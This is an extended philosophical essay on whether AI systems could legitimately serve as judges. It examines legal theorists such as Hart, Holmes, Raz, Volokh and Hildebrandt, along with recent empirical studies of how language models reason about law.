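Supporters of AI judges might say that fast, cheap and accurate rulings would make up for the missing reasons. Courts are slow, which hurts the poor most. Afrouzi, following the legal scholar Frederick Wilmot-Smith, answers that backlogs result from a political choice to underfund the courts. Governments could reduce them without giving up anything of value, so nobody has to choose between backlogs and AI judges. He thinks the difficult question is how much we are willing to pay for rulings based on reasons.

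This is only a partial answer. A claimant who will wait four years for a hearing cannot increase the court's budget, so for her the choice may be real. And if reasons can be traded for other benefits, some savings might be large enough to justify giving up reasons in small disputes, even if not in a murder trial.

Afrouzi also has to explain why his argument doesn't rule out traffic lights. He says a red light decides nothing, because the law itself demands that drivers stop when the light is red. But a parliament could also require by law that motorists pay whatever parking fine a program calculates. A motorist who asked why she had to pay would be told that a statute required it, which is a reason of the right kind. Afrouzi could reply that the law settles beforehand what a red light requires, whereas this statute would leave the program to work out what each motorist owed, which is a judge's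 job. That distinction is sensible, but it is one of degree, because the program would resemble the light more closely the more precisely the statute said how to calculate the fine.

### Holmes's bad man and Hart's judge

If the law were only what courts will do, the Martian and the monster would know it better than any lawyer. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes came close to defining it that way in *The Path of the Law*, an address he gave in Boston in 1897. He asked his audience to look at the law as a bad man would, someone who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid paying damages or going to jail. Such a man has no interest in axioms but wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do. Holmes said that by the law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

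Hart answered this kind of theory in *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), by first distinguishing habits from rules. Most people in a town may go to the cinema every week out of habit, whereas a rule required men in the England of his day to take off their hats in church. People mark the difference with words such as "must" and "ought". On the predictive theory, these words mean only that someone who breaks the rule will probably suffer for it.

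Hart objected that this leaves out the judge, who takes the rule as her guide and its breach as her reason for punishing the offender. A spectator can treat the rule as a forecast of her behaviour, but she cannot. Davis noted that this would be circular, because a judge who tried to find the law by predicting her own ruling would have nothing to go on until she had decided. She could try to predict the appeal court instead, but judges on the highest court have no higher court to predict. Holmes himself then sat on the highest court of Massachusetts, so his bad man's predictions would have been partly about Holmes's own rulings.

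A machine that predicts human judges avoids the circle because it forecasts someone else's decision, but it still depends on a judge, real or imagined, who treats the rule as a reason. Afrouzi thinks the machine's ruling therefore has no reasons of its own, but borrowed reasons may count for more than he allows. A trial judge who follows a precedent she thinks mistaken also lets another court's reasoning settle the case, and nobody says she decided without a reason. The people who installed the machine could tell Tom that he should pay because a good judge would have ordered it, which at least attempts to justify the order. Afrouzi's best answer is that the reason belongs to those people, and the machine doesn't act on it.

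### Text-driven and data-driven law

Afrouzi notes that his distinction resembles one that the Dutch legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt had already drawn between text-driven and data-driven law. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, she argues that law protects people partly because it is written in ordinary language. Because words are ambiguous, anyone affected by a law can argue for a different reading of it. Under the rule of law, an independent court must eventually settle the dispute. Hildebrandt (2020) writes in *Code-Driven Law* that a text's meaning is not self-evident, so whoever settles it has to give reasons for choosing one reading over another.

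Hildebrandt distinguishes data-driven law, which relies on statistical predictors, from code-driven law, which relies on rule-based systems. Much in a data-driven system depends on choices that lawyers may know nothing about, such as whether the data include cases that settled out of court, how those cases were labelled, and what counted as success in training. The cyclist can dispute a reading of the rule by arguing that a bicycle is not a vehicle. If a program gives a 70 percent chance that a court will exclude her, she has no reading to dispute and can only argue that the data or the model is bad.

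Hildebrandt is less hostile to these systems than Afrouzi is. *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Hildebrandt, 2017) takes up another of Holmes's remarks, that the life of the law is experience and not merely logic. Machine learning also draws on a kind of experience, so she expects it to predict the law far better than earlier programs that relied on logic. She doesn't want courts to reject the technology, but she wants people to be able to challenge it on its own terms, with countervailing power that is built into the design and doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the software.

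Language models blur Hildebrandt's distinction because they learn from data but produce text. The cyclist can quote a model's opinion and argue that it misreads the ban, but this is the kind of challenge Hildebrandt values only if the reasons the cyclist attacks had some influence on the ruling. If she refutes them and the model writes new reasons for the same result, her argument has not affected the ruling.

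### The inductions lawyers already make

The American legal philosopher Gerald Postema warns in his book *Law's Rule* against replacing legal judgement with artificial intelligence. In *Deconstructing the Dichotomy*, Ahmet Bilal Aytekin shares Postema's concern for the parts of law in which people deliberate and take part, but rejects his strict division between human and computational reasoning. He argues that machine learning follows an inductive model of prediction that lawyers already use. He draws on Holmes and on Thomas Grant and Damon Wischik, who argue in *On the Path to AI* (2020) that law and computing went through similar revolutions. Lawyers and programmers once saw their work as deducing results from rules, and both fields later turned to prediction from experience.

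Statistical prediction resembles the work of a lawyer who reads forty rulings on defective brakes and warns a manufacturer that it will probably lose. It also resembles part of what judges do when they identify a principle that a series of cases follows but no earlier court has stated. But the judge arrives at a principle that the losing side can dispute, and she may reject it as wrong even though it fits the cases. A statistical predictor produces only numerical weights, which nobody offers as reasons.

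Aytekin's reply therefore counts against the view that induction has no place in law. It is a weaker objection to Afrouzi, who accepts that judges rely partly on causes and correlations and argues only that a ruling should not rest on them alone. Aytekin leaves open whether law's authority is inherently human or whether a machine could reproduce its function.

### Whether a language model only correlates

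Afrouzi writes that, metaphors aside, AI of the relevant kind only predicts. A language model begins its training by learning to predict the next piece of text, but that doesn't settle what it learns to do in order to predict well. A program that learns to predict the answers in an arithmetic book might memorise which answers follow which sums, or it might learn to add. To find out which, someone would have to give it a sum that wasn't in the book. Developers also later train models on whether their answers are good, not only on whether they match existing text.

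A language model that merely predicted what judges do should be good at imitating them. But in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), models tended to follow the law and disregard nonlegal factors, and they failed to mimic professional judges even when prompted to. This is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because the models may have picked up the official account that judges merely follow the law. *Judge AI* (2026) supports Afrouzi better, since its models appeared to lean towards upholding the lower court, as appeal courts do in the great majority of real cases. A person appealing could reasonably object that the high rate at which appeals fail is not a reason to reject hers.

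Weak test scores are poor evidence that models only correlate. In *LexGenius* (2025), a benchmark of legal skills, models did much worse on cases with ambiguity or conflicting values, and the paper concludes that they rely "solely on statistical correlations". Law students also do worse on such cases, but nobody concludes that they rely only on correlations. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models could use the dates to work out that an earlier case cannot overrule a later one, without following the arguments in the opinions. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, 2025), models comparing a new case with precedents were highly accurate on the surface comparison, but scored only 11 to 34 percent when they had to identify the differences, work out which mattered and combine the steps. This is roughly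 what one would expect from systems that match surface features, although the results are for 2025 models.

By contrast, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some models made judgments similar to those of human participants about whether people had broken a rule. The models' answers depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose. The cases were newly written, to test whether a model can do more than repeat answers it has seen.

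Researchers can also look inside a model for the "factors" that legal experts use to compare cases. Kevin Ashley, who built HYPO, helped to do this with 26 factors from trade-secrets law, such as whether the owner took security measures. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, gave three small language models short invented stories and recorded the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers could use that activity to detect, almost perfectly, whether a story contained a given factor. A single internal feature, chosen for the purpose, scored about 0.95 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sets of five random features scored between 0.53 and 0.58.

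The models therefore carry information about legally important facts, but a program that only counted words and word pairs also did almost perfectly on the same stories. The models' activity may reflect the usual wording of a factor and not the factor itself. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best indicator both that a rival could have worked out a secret by taking the product apart and that a rival had actually done so, although a lawyer has to keep those two facts separate.

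Zhang and Ashley propose two further tests. Researchers could change the legally important fact in a story while keeping the wording almost the same, for instance by having someone other than the owner take the security measures. They could also suppress or amplify a feature in the model and see whether the output changes. If weakening the feature for security measures made the model treat the owner as careless, and rule accordingly, the factor would have some of the role it has in a lawyer's argument. If the written reasons changed but the ruling did not, Afrouzi's suspicion would look correct.

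Neither result would be visible in the opinion alone. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which examines a model's reasoning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, ranks appropriate reasoning above agreement with the court's result, as Afrouzi does. It looks for reasoning that rests on the facts of the case and applies the relevant article of the Convention. But a model could write reasons that meet both conditions after something else has settled the outcome.

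Afrouzi would probably not change his mind even if the tests favoured the machine. He calls an AI whose decisions have a normative basis "purely fictional", and he could say that the model had merely learned a correlation between security measures and winning. But one could describe the nerve cells of a human judge in similar terms. He replies that nerve cells correspond to the electric current in a computer, and that human reasoning, unlike an algorithm, cannot be reduced to physical processes. This is the weakest step in his argument. Philosophers often argue that thought is irreducible because physically different brains can have the same thought, but physically different chips can also run the same program. If reasoning is more than the firing of nerve cells for this reason, a rule that a network has learned to apply could also be more than the arithmetic that carries it out.

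## Whether a machine's ruling could bind anyone

Even if researchers had shown that a model ruled against the cyclist because of the park rule, its purpose and the earlier cases, she could still ask why a machine's ruling binds her. This is Avery's "hard" problem.

The problems Avery calls "easy" are serious. People may be unable to see how a program turned a defendant's record into a risk score, but engineers can estimate which facts mattered most, courts can keep logs, and legislators can require disclosure, as they already do for companies that sell shares to the public. Bias is more difficult because people disagree about what fairness requires. A program that predicts reoffending can wrongly flag harmless people at the same rate in two groups, or its warnings can be equally reliable in both. If the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot do both. Avery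 still counts bias as easy, in his sense, because people can describe each kind of fairness and argue about which to prefer. The hard problem would remain even if engineers and lawmakers solved all the easy ones.

### Two identical apples

Avery rejects defining law as something only people can make, because he thinks that would be circular. He looks instead at how people respond to law. He imagines two Pink Lady apples that nobody can tell apart. You recognise the first as food and wouldn't dream of throwing it away, but you feel nothing of the kind about the second. If nobody has tampered with the second and you can find no other explanation, Avery says, a reasonable observer might conclude that it is not an apple, because part of being an apple is to produce those responses. The legal philosopher Donald Regan wrote that law has a "halo", a claim to respect that people feel even if they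 can dispute it. Likewise, if a machine's word-for-word copy of a judgment had no halo, it might not be law.

Someone who feels nothing towards a perfectly good apple has probably lost her appetite, which is no reason to think less of the apple. People's weaker respect for AI rulings also has an obvious explanation, which is that they know a machine wrote the text. In an experiment of Avery's, that knowledge alone lowered people's respect for an identical ruling. Such responses can also change. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, points out that approval of in vitro fertilisation in American polling rose from 26 percent in 1969 to 60 percent by 1978, though whether a child conceived that way is fully a child does not depend on public approval.

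Law differs from apples and children, however, because it partly depends on acceptance. On Hart's account, a legal system exists only where people generally obey its rules and officials accept the tests for what counts as law. If nobody respected any court, there would be no legal system for a machine to work in. But only the system as a whole needs this acceptance. The ruling on the bicycle binds the cyclist even if everyone in her cycling club thinks it absurd. The apple example therefore gives courts a reason to worry about losing public support if they hand most of their work to machines, but it doesn't show that any particular machine ruling would fail to be law.

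### Someone to answer for the ruling

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) argues that a legal order is legitimate only if a responsible person gives reasons for its decisions in ordinary language. He holds that due process, the guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes something from someone, depends on communication "from persons and for persons". He is mainly concerned with software that replaces lawyers, but his argument also applies to courts.

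One of Pasquale's examples is a red-light camera that fines a motorist directly from her bank account, with no appeal. The fine might seem to achieve the old ideal of "a rule of law, not of men", since no official's prejudice affected it, but Pasquale replies that responsibility has merely moved to the people who wrote the program, and that nobody is accountable unless particular people have to explain what it does. He says people will be responsible for legal decisions until programs can write their own successors. That is closer than it was in 2019, since models now write much of the code at the companies that build them, but people still decide whether a court will use the resulting programs.

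Pasquale draws on the Legal Process school, a group of mid-twentieth-century American jurists. They thought the rule of law required clear rules laid down in advance, fair procedures, and courts that explained how existing law led to the result in the particular case. Avery applies the idea to a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. He thinks she would be owed more than a correct written decision from a machine that had processed her statement and applied the rules perfectly, because someone at the hearing was supposed to listen to her, explain what became of her arguments and take responsibility for the result.

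If listening means taking in a litigant's arguments and letting them affect the outcome, experiments could show whether a machine does it. It is harder to see how a machine could take responsibility for a ruling, but human judges don't always do so either. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's petition to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to speak for the girl, who was told that surgeons were removing her appendix. When she learned the truth and sued, the US Supreme Court held in 1978 that the judge was immune. Judges still answer for their rulings, mainly because higher courts can reverse them and the public can criticise them. A higher court could reverse a machine just as easily, but criticism and disgrace affect only someone who minds them. This may be the strongest reason to insist on a human judge.

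### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that judging in a democracy requires judges who could one day be defendants themselves, as a juror who convicts a careless driver could be. This possibility gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality, and it means that the people are ruling themselves. They don't claim that juries arose for this reason, but they think it is one of the best reasons to keep them. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) hold that role-reversibility would be a reason to keep human judges even if machines produced better results in every respect. They add that it makes judges more merciful, and that mercy is impossible to automate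 even in principle.

Taken literally, the condition would disqualify many human judges. A judge who is a citizen cannot face the deportation she orders, and a youth court judge is too old to be tried there. A defender of the condition could reply that these judges are still subject to the law in general and might be brought before another court, whereas a language model could not.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) opposes AI judges on other grounds but doesn't think this objection succeeds. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* argues that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For example, if one end is to restrain judges, the threat of prosecution may restrain a person who fears prison. It would do nothing to a machine, but people could test the machine for excessive harshness and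 correct it. This reply is good if role reversal is a way of making judges careful, but less convincing if the aim is self-rule, because no test result would make the machine a fellow citizen.

Self-rule is also central to the deliberative view, on which law gets its authority from people reasoning together. Avery traces this view to Aristotle, who thought a good citizen must know both how to rule and how to be ruled. Avery also finds it in the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that norms are valid only if everyone they might affect could agree to them in rational discussion. On this view, ideas like justice and democracy get their meaning partly from continuing disagreement, which a machine would cut short if it issued rulings without joining in the argument.

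Much of this deliberation takes place before a case reaches court. If an elected council debated the park rule in public, the rule keeps the benefit of that debate when a machine applies it to a car. The deliberative view matters more in the penumbra, because the council never discussed bicycles and whoever decides the case is adding to the rule. But when three appeal judges confer in private, the whole town isn't reasoning together either. It may matter more whether the townspeople can criticise the ruling and get the council to change the rule, which they could do whether a judge or a machine made the ruling.

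Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, makes the stronger claim about hard cases that supporters of algorithmic judging cannot reject the standard account of what judges do without also rejecting the practice it describes. On his view, they would then be replacing adjudication rather than improving it. He may be right, but people living under the replacement would still want to know whether they should obey its rulings.

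### Chief Justice Robots

Volokh doesn't mind how an AI judge reaches its result if its reasons persuade. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average contestant does. It doesn't have to be perfect, because the human judges it would replace aren't perfect either.

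Volokh chose persuasion as the standard because experts disagree about which rulings are correct, but each can say whether an opinion has convinced her. He would have the machine decide cases by the same standard. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for every possible result, then choose the result whose opinion was most persuasive.

At first the machine would only draft opinions for a human judge to check. Volokh compares the next step to a law firm promoting an associate. The partners check every draft for years, then stop once they decide that her work is generally good enough. He argues that people who keep finding a machine's rulings convincing cannot sensibly say that it is bad at judging.

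This standard is least reliable when the machine writes very well. Suppose its opinion for admitting the bicycle would persuade eight of ten panellists and its opinion for excluding it would persuade seven. The machine would admit the bicycle. But at least five panellists would accept either opinion if they read it alone, so their agreement is evidence of good writing more than of what the rule requires. Volokh expects retired judges to be good at resisting manipulation, but they would probably resist it better if they read both opinions, as he suggests a judge might do with drafts from an AI assistant.

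Passing Volokh's test would not give the machine authority, just as faultless reasoning does not give a law professor authority. The comparison with the law firm supports this, because even an associate who writes excellent drafts becomes a partner only when the partners promote her. Passing the test could give people a good reason to appoint a machine, but they would still have to appoint it.

### Appointment by law

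Volokh thinks that AI judges in the United States would generally need a constitutional amendment. Article III, which establishes the federal courts, seems to him to assume human judges, partly because federal judges must take an oath and receive a salary. He also thinks an amendment would be the right approach, because such a large change ought to have very broad support. Judicial posts that Congress created by statute may be an exception. Businesses could also agree in their contracts to let an AI arbitrator settle their disputes, and its authority would then come from their consent.

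Positivists can generalise this argument. If legal authority depends on the rules that officials follow about who may decide, a legislature with the power to create courts could let a machine decide cases, and the machine's rulings would bind for the same reason as a judge's. On this account, a decision need not come from reasoning. In 1818, for example, an English court upheld the right of Abraham Thornton, whom a private accuser had charged with murder, to settle the charge by combat. Thornton went free when the accuser declined to fight, and Parliament abolished trial by battle the following year.

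In a footnote, Avery replies that the positivist argument sidesteps his concern because it deals with legal validity in the abstract, not with the practices that make law legitimate in the eyes of the people it governs. He is right that these are different, but the reply narrows his problem. The positivist plausibly holds that a machine's output could be law if lawmakers with the power to make it law said it was. Whether they should say so is still unclear, as is whether the cyclist would have any reason to obey apart from the threat of enforcement. Thornton's case suggests that appointment alone cannot give her one.

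### Raz and the more accurate machine

Raz, the positivist who compared morality to foreign law, tried to explain when people have such a reason. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argued that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. In his example, two people ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. She should decide it on the reasons that already apply to them, such as who promised what. Once she has ruled, they should act on her ruling and stop weighing those reasons for themselves, since otherwise there was no point in asking her.

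Suppose there are a hundred disputes like the one between Tom and Chris, and each has a right answer. Tom would get 60 of them right by himself, a human judge would get 80 right and a machine 90. On Raz's account, Tom does better to follow the judge than his own judgement, and better still to follow the machine. He wouldn't gain by making an exception whenever he disagreed with it. If there are only two possible answers and the mistakes are independent, Tom and the machine will disagree in 42 cases, and the machine will be right in 36 of them.

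On these figures, the machine has a better claim to Tom's obedience than the judge. The calculation does not depend on whether the machine is conscious or could ever be a defendant. But the figures would be hard to obtain. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* discusses attempts to show that machines are more accurate by measuring the real-world consequences of bail decisions, and concludes that such comparisons are very difficult in any particular area of law, including bail. In a hard case there may be no agreed answer to check rulings against. Volokh's panel could not supply the figures, because it measures whether experts agree with a ruling, while Raz's test is whether the people who obey it do what they have most reason to do.

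Raz's test can also give different answers for different people. If Tom remembers paying Chris and the machine finds that he didn't, Tom knows the machine is wrong. He may still have reason to pay, because courts could not end disputes if every loser was free to ignore a ruling he thought mistaken. But this reason depends on other people treating the ruling as final. Raz thought a political authority could hardly be legitimate unless it had effective power. If Tom ran a more accurate program on his own laptop, its ruling would not settle the dispute, because neither Chris nor the bailiffs would have to follow it. Even the most accurate machine would therefore need something like appointment before its rulings could bind anyone.

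Raz recognised another limit, on matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Few people would want even an infallible program to choose their spouse. Raz was thinking of individuals, but a community might feel the same about abortion or the right to own a gun, and prefer its own mistakes to a machine's right answers. Volokh leaves room for this view by suggesting that an all-human council, perhaps chosen for wisdom and not legal skill, could review an AI supreme court's rulings on the most contested questions. The importance of deciding for oneself is a good argument for human judges because it would hold even if the machine were always right. It is much weaker for parking fines and unpaid invoices, where most people would rather have the right answer.

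Raz also held that a directive can have authority only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how people should act. Afrouzi would say that a machine's ruling is only a forecast. If so, it could not meet this condition unless a person or institution adopted it as their own view.

### A judge's signature

A judge could adopt the ruling by signing it, and it would then bind the parties as Birss's ChatGPT paragraph did. They would also have a person to criticise, who could one day be a defendant herself. Whether anyone has heard them depends on what she does before signing. A judge who receives sixty drafts in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and the woman contesting her fine could fairly say nobody listened to her.

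Giving the judge more time might not improve the results. On the figures above, she and the machine would disagree in 26 of the hundred cases, and the machine would be right in 18 of those. If she imposed her own view every time, the number of correct rulings would fall from 90 to 80. She can improve on the machine only if she is right in more than half the cases where she overrules it. If she overruled it six times and was right five times, for instance, there would be 94 correct rulings. To do that, she would have to know where the machine tends to go wrong, which is a different skill from deciding cases well.

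People who insist on a human decision must therefore accept that, once machines are accurate enough, a litigant will sometimes get a wrong result that a machine would have avoided. They can argue, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do, that having a human decide is worth these errors. People who would rely on the machine must accept that an automatic signature makes its rulings enforceable but no more worthy of obedience. The case for obeying them would depend on the machine's record, which the public would need to be able to check.

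A court could instead let the machine rule in its own name and give every loser the right to a new hearing before a human judge. Anyone who wanted a human hearing could have one, and judges would not spend their days approving drafts. But if every loser appealed and the judge decided each case independently, 18 of every 26 successful appeals would overturn a correct ruling.

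## What would be lost if machines replaced judges

Courts do more than decide cases correctly. Judges fit the law to cases nobody foresaw, and over time they change it. Courts also give people a public place to argue about what is fair, and the daily work of deciding cases keeps lawyers and judges skilled. Critics of AI judges fear that replacing human judges would put all four at risk. If they are right, a machine that decided 90 cases in 100 correctly could still leave a country with a worse legal system than judges who decided 80 correctly.

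How much would be lost depends on what the machine does. Hildebrandt (2023) distinguishes systems whose output itself has legal effect, such as a prediction that settles a case, from tools that help a human decision-maker, such as a search engine for precedents. Some losses would occur only if machines replaced judges, but others could occur even if machines only assisted them.

### The legal singularity

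The boldest promise on the other side is the "legal singularity", a term used by the legal scholar and entrepreneur Benjamin Alarie. In 2016 he predicted that more data and better inference would make the law "functionally complete", as Deakin and Markou (2020) explain in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*. People might still dispute the facts, but once a court had found them, the legal consequences would be clear. In a 2023 book, Abdi Aidid and Alarie describe a legal order in which practically any legal question gets an instant and just answer. Drivers, for example, would no longer have to guess what a judge might later call reasonable care, because a device could tell them at once.

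Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, rejects this programme but accepts the complaint that courts are slow, expensive and hard for many people to reach. Aidid and Alarie add that legal uncertainty favours the rich, who can pay for advice and exploit ambiguities. Someone who is owed £400 will rarely hire a lawyer who charges £250 an hour. People who go to court without a lawyer often find the system intimidating and turn to whatever other source of answers they can find, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI and the evolving risks to justice*. Some of them would realistically get no ruling unless a machine gave one.

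Judges also disagree with each other. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American immigration judges who heard similar cases. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 88 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 5 percent. A machine that applied one standard to everyone would remove that variation, but any error in the standard would affect everyone.

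Lucy calls the believers in this future "technological evangelists" and objects that they assume legal uncertainty is bad. He is too hard on them, because an ambiguity that only the rich can exploit plainly is bad. His account of hard cases suggests a better answer. A tenant who doesn't know that her landlord must return her deposit is uncertain about a point that courts may have settled long ago. A cheap and reliable adviser would remove her uncertainty without anyone having to abolish hard cases.

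### Practical wisdom and mercy

In *The Epistemological Dilemma of Algorithmic Justice*, accepted by *Law and Philosophy* in February 2026, Zheng argues that turning law into computation destroys three capacities of judges. The first is narrative integrity, which seems close to the care Dworkin's novelists take to continue a single story. The second is social intelligence, a feel for the setting in which people acted. The third is practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what a particular situation requires.

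Aristotle explained that law needs equity because lawmakers have to write in general terms, and sooner or later those terms give a bad result in a particular case. The judge should then decide as the lawmakers would have done if they had known about the case. He compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. Suppose a council bans vehicles from a park, and a father drives in because his daughter has fallen into the pond and stopped breathing. His car is plainly a vehicle, so a judge who applied the rule mechanically would convict him. A wise judge would see that the council never had him in mind. If she thinks the wording requires her to convict him, she can still show mercy by imposing no penalty.

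Lucy finds the same need for judgement in four kinds of hard case. Sometimes no rule clearly applies, as when British judges decided in 1932 whether a manufacturer owed a duty of care to the person who consumed its product. Sometimes two rules conflict. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), an heir had murdered the man who made the will, and New York judges had to choose between enforcing the valid will and holding that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Judges may agree on a rule but disagree about what it means, as English courts did over "intention" in murder. Sometimes every answer is morally troubling. In 2000 the Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins when the operation would kill one of them.

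Zheng thinks AI cannot do this work because law is open and depends on purposes, moral commitments and social context, while AI only follows fixed rules or imitates patterns. The objection fits rule-based systems well. It is weaker against language models, because a model that makes an exception for the war memorial would probably make one for the father too. To find out whether it would do as well with the twins, people would have to test it on new cases, and they would first have to agree on what counts as doing well.

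Frazier and Cox (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss Courtney Cox's argument that judges, like machines, often struggle to explain their decisions when they are unsure what they ought to do. *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?* (2026) makes the harsher claim that the predominant style of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled reasoning. Because judicial opinions are ideal training material for AI, a machine could learn this flawed reasoning along with the law.

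Mercy is harder to replace than flexibility. If a machine waives the fine for every parent of a drowning child, it has added an exception to the rule, and the next such parent can claim it as a right. Mercy, strictly speaking, is leniency that an offender cannot claim. Human judges face the same difficulty, since sparing one offender and punishing another just like him is unfair to the second. A defender of human judges can reply that mercy matters because it comes from someone who could imagine standing in the dock herself. Losing that would matter to a guilty person awaiting sentence, but very little to two companies disputing an invoice. Judges could use AI assistance without losing it, although a judge who reads a recommended sentence before hearing the offender may find it harder to be moved by him.

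### How doctrine could stop changing

In 1951 the English Court of Appeal held, by a majority, that a person who made a careless statement owed no duty of care to someone who relied on it and lost money, unless the two had a contract. Lucy notes that lawyers thought the question settled for about a decade. By 1962 reasonable lawyers disagreed about it, and in 1963 the House of Lords rejected the 1951 answer in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*.

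If a machine trained on past rulings had replaced the judges in 1955, it would have found a clear ruling against such a duty and followed it. Engineers would then have trained the next machine on a record that included this new decision and so leaned slightly more against the duty. Lawyers would have noticed that these claims always failed and stopped bringing them. No court would then have seen the new facts that made the old rule look unjust, even if the machine had read the law correctly at every step.

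Disagreement can fade quickly in this way. If 30 of 100 human rulings on an open question favour a new reading, a machine that always adopts the more common reading will decide the next 100 cases the old way, leaving the new reading with 30 rulings in 200, or 15 percent. After another 200 cases it will have 7.5 percent, although nobody has made a new argument against it. Engineers could instead have the machine adopt the new reading in 30 percent of cases, but then claimants with identical cases would win or lose by chance, which is the inconsistency that Aidid and Alarie want to end.

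A single new ruling also counts for less in a statistical model than in a court. Markou cites Reuben Binns's observation that new data adds to a model but does not overrule it. If 200 cases deny a duty and the highest court then recognises one, lower courts must follow the highest court, but a simple predictor treats the new ruling as one case in 201. A predictor might even miss the change altogether. *Hedley Byrne* changed the law, but the claimants lost because the bank whose statement they had relied on had disclaimed responsibility for it. A program could have correctly forecast the bank's win without detecting the change.

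Engineers can partly fix this by giving more weight to higher courts and recent rulings, or by having a language model read the new judgment before it decides. How well this works is uncertain. Daniel Ho of Stanford University told The Verge in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that the way AI systems handle changing precedent is "unclear and undocumented". Even a fully up-to-date system would only follow changes that others had made.

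Markou, working with Deakin, describes law as something that evolves. Litigants supply variation by bringing unfamiliar facts to court, judges select among the arguments, and precedent retains the result. In their view, machine learning resembles the correction of errors on appeal, but it does not stretch old concepts to cover new things. This was a fair description of the predictive systems of 2020, but a language model can now argue for a new principle, and a court could instruct it to choose the best reading of the law even if another is more common. The danger of stagnation is therefore greatest with machines that predict decisions. A machine that looked for the best reading could change the law too much, so someone would have to decide how much it was allowed to change.

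Legal concepts can also become fixed without anyone noticing. Deakin and Markou's example is the line between employees and independent contractors, which economic and political pressures have shaped over time. A program that sorted couriers into one group or the other would make a political choice look like a classification. In the same volume, Sylvie Delacroix warns that simplified guidance makes people conform and weakens the pressure for moral change. She considers systems that keep learning values from the behavior of the people around them, but these would help only while those people still acted on their own moral views instead of copying the machine.

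Some changes in the law begin when people see familiar facts differently. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch's example of a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law vulgar, looks again and comes to find her refreshingly simple. Courts occasionally do something similar. In 1991 the House of Lords abandoned the rule in English law that a husband generally could not be guilty of raping his wife. No new discovery about marriage prompted the change, and a machine trained only on earlier rulings would have had little basis for reconsidering the rule.

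Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, expects AI to speed up legal change in some areas. Suppose a man wants $10,000 from the seller of a faulty van. He thinks he has a 70 percent chance of winning, and she thinks he has a 50 percent chance. If a trial costs each of them $3,000, he will accept $4,000 or more and she will pay up to $8,000, so they can settle. If AI cuts the cost to $500 each, he wants at least $6,500, she will pay at most $5,500, and they go to court. More trials give judges more chances to revise precedent. AI also helps people write more complete contracts, which prevent disputes, so Thompson predicts that legal change will speed up most clearly in areas such as accident law, where the parties usually have no contract. Overloaded courts might raise their fees, he adds, and cancel the effect.

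Thompson's argument assumes that the courts receiving these extra cases are willing to change their minds. It is a good reply to the claim that lawyers' use of AI must freeze the law, but it doesn't apply if the judge is a machine that repeats its earlier answers. AI assistance for judges could also slow change if most of them consulted the same model and gradually adopted the reading it usually gave, even though each judge still signed her own ruling.

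### Arguing about fairness in public

People agree that judges should be fair but disagree about what that involves. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists accuracy, following the law whatever the judge thinks of the result, and having no personal stake among the components of fairness, and notes that some components conflict. Lucy quotes the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, who observed that judges weigh justice, common sense, public policy and convenience against each other and that no single scale measures them all. Reasonable judges can therefore give the same considerations different weights. Courts do this weighing openly. Each side argues for its own weighting, the judges publish their reasons, and a dissent may persuade a later court.

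With a machine, somebody chooses the weights before any dispute arises. Markou argues that this doesn't remove discretion but moves it into choices about data and the score that triggers a penalty. If an agency investigates everyone whose fraud score exceeds 70, a claimant with a score of 71 can dispute her income, but she may have no legal way to argue that the threshold should have been 80. The officials and contractors who chose it may never have discussed it in public. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) adds that predictive systems assess a person through patterns in a population, while law claims to judge the individual.

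Markou also draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished two responses to a failed expectation. A weather forecaster who is wrong revises the forecast, but when someone steals a bicycle, a court keeps the rule against theft and holds the thief to it. Markou fears that a legal system that updated itself continuously from data would start to revise its rules as if they were forecasts. It might raise a road's speed limit, for instance, because most drivers broke it, without anyone having argued that the road was safe at the higher speed. Such a system, which he calls "engineered autopoiesis", would keep the vocabulary of law but no longer renew itself through argument.

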